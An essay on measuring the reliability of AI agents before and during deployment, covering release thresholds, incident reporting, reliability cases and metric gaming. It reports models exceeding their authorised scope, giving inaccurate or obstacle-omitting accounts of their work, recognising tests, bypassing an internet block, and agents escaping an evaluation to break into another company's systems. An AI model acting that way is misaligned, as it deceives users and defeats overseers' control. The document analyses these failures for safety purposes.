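In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model was unreliable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the findings, which The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 September. The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar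 in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). An airline's AI agent would exceed its scope in the same way if a passenger asked it to change her seat and it rebooked her whole family.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its permitted scope. An agent that treats a missing permission as an obstacle to push through will finish more tasks but break more rules, so its accuracy would rise and its compliance would fall in the Princeton scheme.

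This is stronger evidence that capability doesn't bring reliability than a slow trend would be, though the reports give no figures. OpenAI also describes the problem as one of alignment, which the Princeton scheme leaves out. The model may have misreported its work because it lost track of what it had done, which is unreliability in the ordinary sense, or because it was concealing what it had done. The user would be misled in both cases.

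OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only two to seven weeks after the planned October launch of its predecessor, GPT-6.1. Besides dealing with GPT-6.1's unreliability, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after a separate incident and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

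The new model still has a related fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The card includes a section on "blocker deception". An airline agent with this fault might report that it had paid a refund and not mention that the identity check had failed. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for users' hardest projects, where few users will check every step, so the omissions matter more.

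OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which was worse in this respect than GPT-6, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be far better than GPT-6.1 was, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, and the reports don't give a number for the "bar" that Jain mentioned. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times or relaxed it.

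OpenAI is more explicit about capability. Its *Path to Astra* defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity as the ability of a suitably equipped model to discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human guidance. A model at that level requires stronger safeguards. This threshold is based on what a model can do at its best, whereas a reliability threshold would be based on how it performs in repeated, ordinary use.

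Developers who use GPT-6.2 are now partly responsible for keeping it within scope. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide suggests instructing the model to make reasonable assumptions if they are reversible, to ask when the scope of a task changes significantly, and to check before doing anything irreversible. This is sensible advice, but Replit's agent also had an instruction not to proceed without approval. Pan and colleagues argue that limits must be enforced by separate software that the agent can't change.

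### Four premises for measuring first

The Princeton researchers want companies to evaluate an agent's reliability before they let it work unsupervised. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Accuracy doesn't reveal the failures that matter most.
2. When an agent acts on its own, people can't catch those failures in time.
3. Reliability metrics predict failures in live use.
4. Operators can set thresholds that tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

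There is good evidence that accuracy misses important failures. Agents with the same success rate differ widely in consistency and in the harm they do, and GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing tasks as it got worse at respecting limits. That claim is weaker for a narrow job that an agent gets right 99% of the time, because consistency can hardly vary at that level. The main things left to find out are how bad the remaining failures are and whether the agent can flag them.

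Whether people can catch failures in time depends on how fast the damage happens. In a training run on 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around a block on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. That would be soon enough to stop a slow series of mistaken bookings, but not the deletion of a database. Human review doesn't guarantee safety either. Pan and colleagues cite a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court.

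Software can catch some of the failures that people would miss. Pan and colleagues want the software to respond more strongly as the risk rises, from extra logging through human confirmation to isolating the system. A second agent is a less dependable check. If the airline's agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and a second agent catches nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.5% of refunds will still be wrong. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If both agents misread the same fare rule, the second could miss nearly all of the first one's errors.

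The third premise has the least support. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether reliability metrics predict live failures. Such a test would score perhaps 20 agents before release, count their failures per 1,000 live tasks, and check whether the reliability scores predicted those failures better than accuracy alone. The Princeton group matched its metrics to well-known incidents after they had happened, which is much weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues caution that most recent studies of agents rely on simulated tasks or on faults the researchers made up, and that field data must confirm their results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

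Behaviour in deployment is even harder to predict when models can recognise tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising them than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that a model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores is probably less aligned. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it behaves better during it. But an operator would be unwise to assume that a model will behave the same in deployment as it did in tests.

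Thresholds are easier to set for one job than for agents in general. The airline can use its own staff's error rate as the standard. If employees get one refund in 200 wrong, and the agent's errors are no more serious than theirs, an agent that gets one in 1,000 wrong would be an improvement, even though its 99.9% success rate is far below the 99.999% at the top of the Princeton range. Some failures that staff would never commit, such as cancelling every booking on a flight, need a separate and much stricter limit.

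It is hard to show that an agent meets the threshold. Suppose the airline requires 99% success and tests each agent on 200 different requests, allowing two failures. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail this test about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would pass about 6% of the time. Pan and colleagues note that the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge can also change the result. A larger test would reduce the role of luck, but testing against the strictest thresholds would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

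Together, the premises make a good case for testing an agent before it takes unsupervised actions that are hard to reverse. They don't justify keeping agents out of all work until researchers agree on a definition of reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues don't call for that. They treat reliability testing as necessary but not sufficient for deployment, to be combined with human oversight, sandboxing and monitoring.

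### Learning reliability through use

Critics of measuring first can reply that engineers learn about reliability through staged deployment, because laboratory tests can't cover everything passengers will type. And if only live failures can show whether the metrics work, a company that waits for proven metrics will never deploy anything.

Self-driving cars show how such learning can work. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive and each time a car on a public road leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

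| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its rate per mile was about seven times lower, so a list of incidents without the mileage would have ranked them in the wrong order. Waymo's monthly numbers also varied about twice as much as a simple model of random events would predict. The company appears to be improving slightly if this extra variation is ignored, but after correcting for it, the trend is indistinguishable from no change. Agents' failures could easily cluster in the same way, for instance if one faulty update caused 20 wrong refunds in a day.

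A disengagement can happen without a crash, and disengagement counts miss cases where a car does something dangerous but nobody takes over. The data also come from testing that companies are required to report, while companies that deploy agents mostly keep their records private.

An airline could learn in a similar way. If it receives 10,000 requests a week and gives its agent 3% of them, the agent will handle 3,000 in ten weeks. If it handled them all without a failure, that would support a claim of 99.9% reliability on real requests. But the airline would have to check every result and delay any payment it couldn't get back. Pan and colleagues recommend a similarly cautious start. At first, agents would do only work that a person confirms, such as extracting information from work orders, and irreversible actions would stay blocked until the controls had been shown to work in the field.

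Staged deployment is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. A fault that destroys a database once in a million requests would probably not appear in the first 3,000, and if it did, the operator would discover it by losing a database. Even ordinary faults can do harm before staged deployment reveals them. A reader who commented on the companion piece by Rabanser and colleagues described retail agents that looked ready at 85% in a demonstration, then gave the same customer different answers on different days. The reader claimed that retailers usually discover this only after launch. This is one person's impression, but running each demonstration request several times would have exposed the problem for very little money.

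Testing also carries risk. In the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into another company's systems, according to Digital Trends. The risk at each stage depends on how much an agent can affect, so a tightly limited deployment can be quite safe.

### Incident reports that count exposure

Princeton researchers want a reporting system for agent failures like the one in aviation, where staff submit anonymous reports in a standard form. The researchers suggest labelling each report with the part of reliability that failed, such as consistency or predictability, so that companies can learn from one another's mistakes.

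Such reports would show how agents fail but not how often. If two airlines each report ten wrong refunds, but one handled 1,000 requests and the other 100,000, their failure rates are 1% and 0.01%. Pan and colleagues therefore want each failure recorded with the agent's exposure (how much work it did, in task-hours or tool calls) and the versions of the model, tools and memory settings in use. They found no public collection of such field data for agents. A registry of agent incidents exists, but they consider it useful for looking up cases, not for estimating rates.

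The two proposals conflict slightly. People report more freely when they are anonymous, but an anonymous report is hard to match with the number of requests a particular company handled. A company that had to withdraw its agent after too many incidents would also have a reason to record fewer of them. One solution would be to use anonymous reports only to learn about causes, and have outside auditors calculate failure rates from complete logs.

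### Release thresholds and reliability cases

The most direct proposal is to require minimum reliability scores before an agent is used outside a test environment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent might need certain levels of consistency and predictability, while an agent that writes code might face stricter limits on destructive operations. They also want the requirements to get stricter as agents gain autonomy. For example, an airline could let an agent draft refunds after modest testing, pay small refunds after more testing, and pay large ones only after much more.

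A company also needs to record why it believes an agent is ready. Reliability engineers call this record a reliability case, a written argument that covers the system's purpose, what counts as failure and the evidence. Pan and colleagues wrote one for the self-driving data. The right-hand column of this table shows what an airline might write.

| Element | California road tests | A refund agent |
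|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the testing rules | Deciding and paying refund requests |
| Operating envelope | California, December 2017 to November 2019, four companies | Requests in English, up to $500, five named tools |
| Failure | The car leaves autonomous mode | Wrong amount, wrong account or skipped identity check |
| Metrics | Disengagements per mile and their trend | Failures per 1,000 requests, by severity |
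| Evidence | Mandatory reports from the road | Repeated, reworded and fault-injected tests, then 3,000 checked live requests |
| Monitoring | Monthly rate against mileage | Weekly rate against requests handled |
| Limits | Ignores differences between vehicles; excludes collisions | Lapses if the model, the fare rules or a tool changes |

The last row is the most demanding because, according to Pan and colleagues, any such change invalidates the old evidence. An airline that repeated all 3,000 live checks after each monthly model update would need 36,000 a year. Retesting only the affected parts would cost less, but a new model could affect every part. Princeton University warns that providers update their models often and that a newer model isn't always more reliable, so skipping the tests would be risky. The expense gives companies a reason to keep the same model version for longer and to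 prefer agents with narrow jobs, which need fewer tests.

Agents that modify themselves are harder to fit into this scheme, because they may change between tests. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change like an engineer's repair. The change would get a version number and independent tests, and engineers would compare the failure rate before and after it. A person would have to confirm any change with serious consequences.

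### NIST's draft and the problem of comparison

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Pan and colleagues describe it as a sequence in which evaluators set objectives, build tests for the particular context, apply the measurements, and then question the evidence. The airline might aim to pay valid refunds and no others, build tests from its own past requests, run them, and then ask whether the sample contained enough bookings with a second carrier.

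The last stage is valuable because a high score on the wrong sample is easy to mistake for reliability. But the framework is an initial draft, and Pan and colleagues describe a procedure without setting a pass mark. An airline that followed every stage would still have to decide how many wrong refunds it could accept.

In March 2026, Princeton researchers responded to NIST's request for information about agent security by asking for standard protocols for testing repeated runs, changed conditions and stated confidence. They also wanted checks on the quality of benchmarks and guidance on how much reliability is needed in different settings, such as healthcare and finance. They argued that NIST's existing frameworks deal with attacks but don't fully cover accidental failures.

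Standard protocols and tests built for a particular context serve different buyers. An airline checking whether an agent can handle its refunds needs a test based on its own requests and rules, while one choosing among ten vendors needs results from the same test. Otherwise, each vendor will present the test on which its agent looks best. A standard could fix the procedure, such as five runs per task and a set share of tool calls made to fail, and let each industry choose its own tasks.

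### How metrics can be gamed

A company that needs a good reliability score before it may sell or use an agent has a reason to raise the score by any means available. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve their scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying agents too early.

Several of the proposed reliability metrics would be easy to game. An agent that refused every difficult request would be more consistent, because it would fail those requests every time, and it would break fewer rules because it did less. A developer who knew that the test used hurried, misspelt paraphrases could train an agent on thousands of them without making it any better at handling a user who changes her mind halfway through. An agent could also learn to state a confidence close to its average success rate every time, which would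 improve its calibration without helping anyone find its mistakes.

Reporting accuracy alongside reliability shows when an agent refuses too much. Private test tasks, written by someone other than the developer and replaced regularly, make it harder to train for the test. Neither fully protects against an agent that recognises when it is being tested. The best check is the agent's record in live use. If its reliability score rises with every version but its failures per 1,000 real requests stay the same, the score is no longer useful to the operator.
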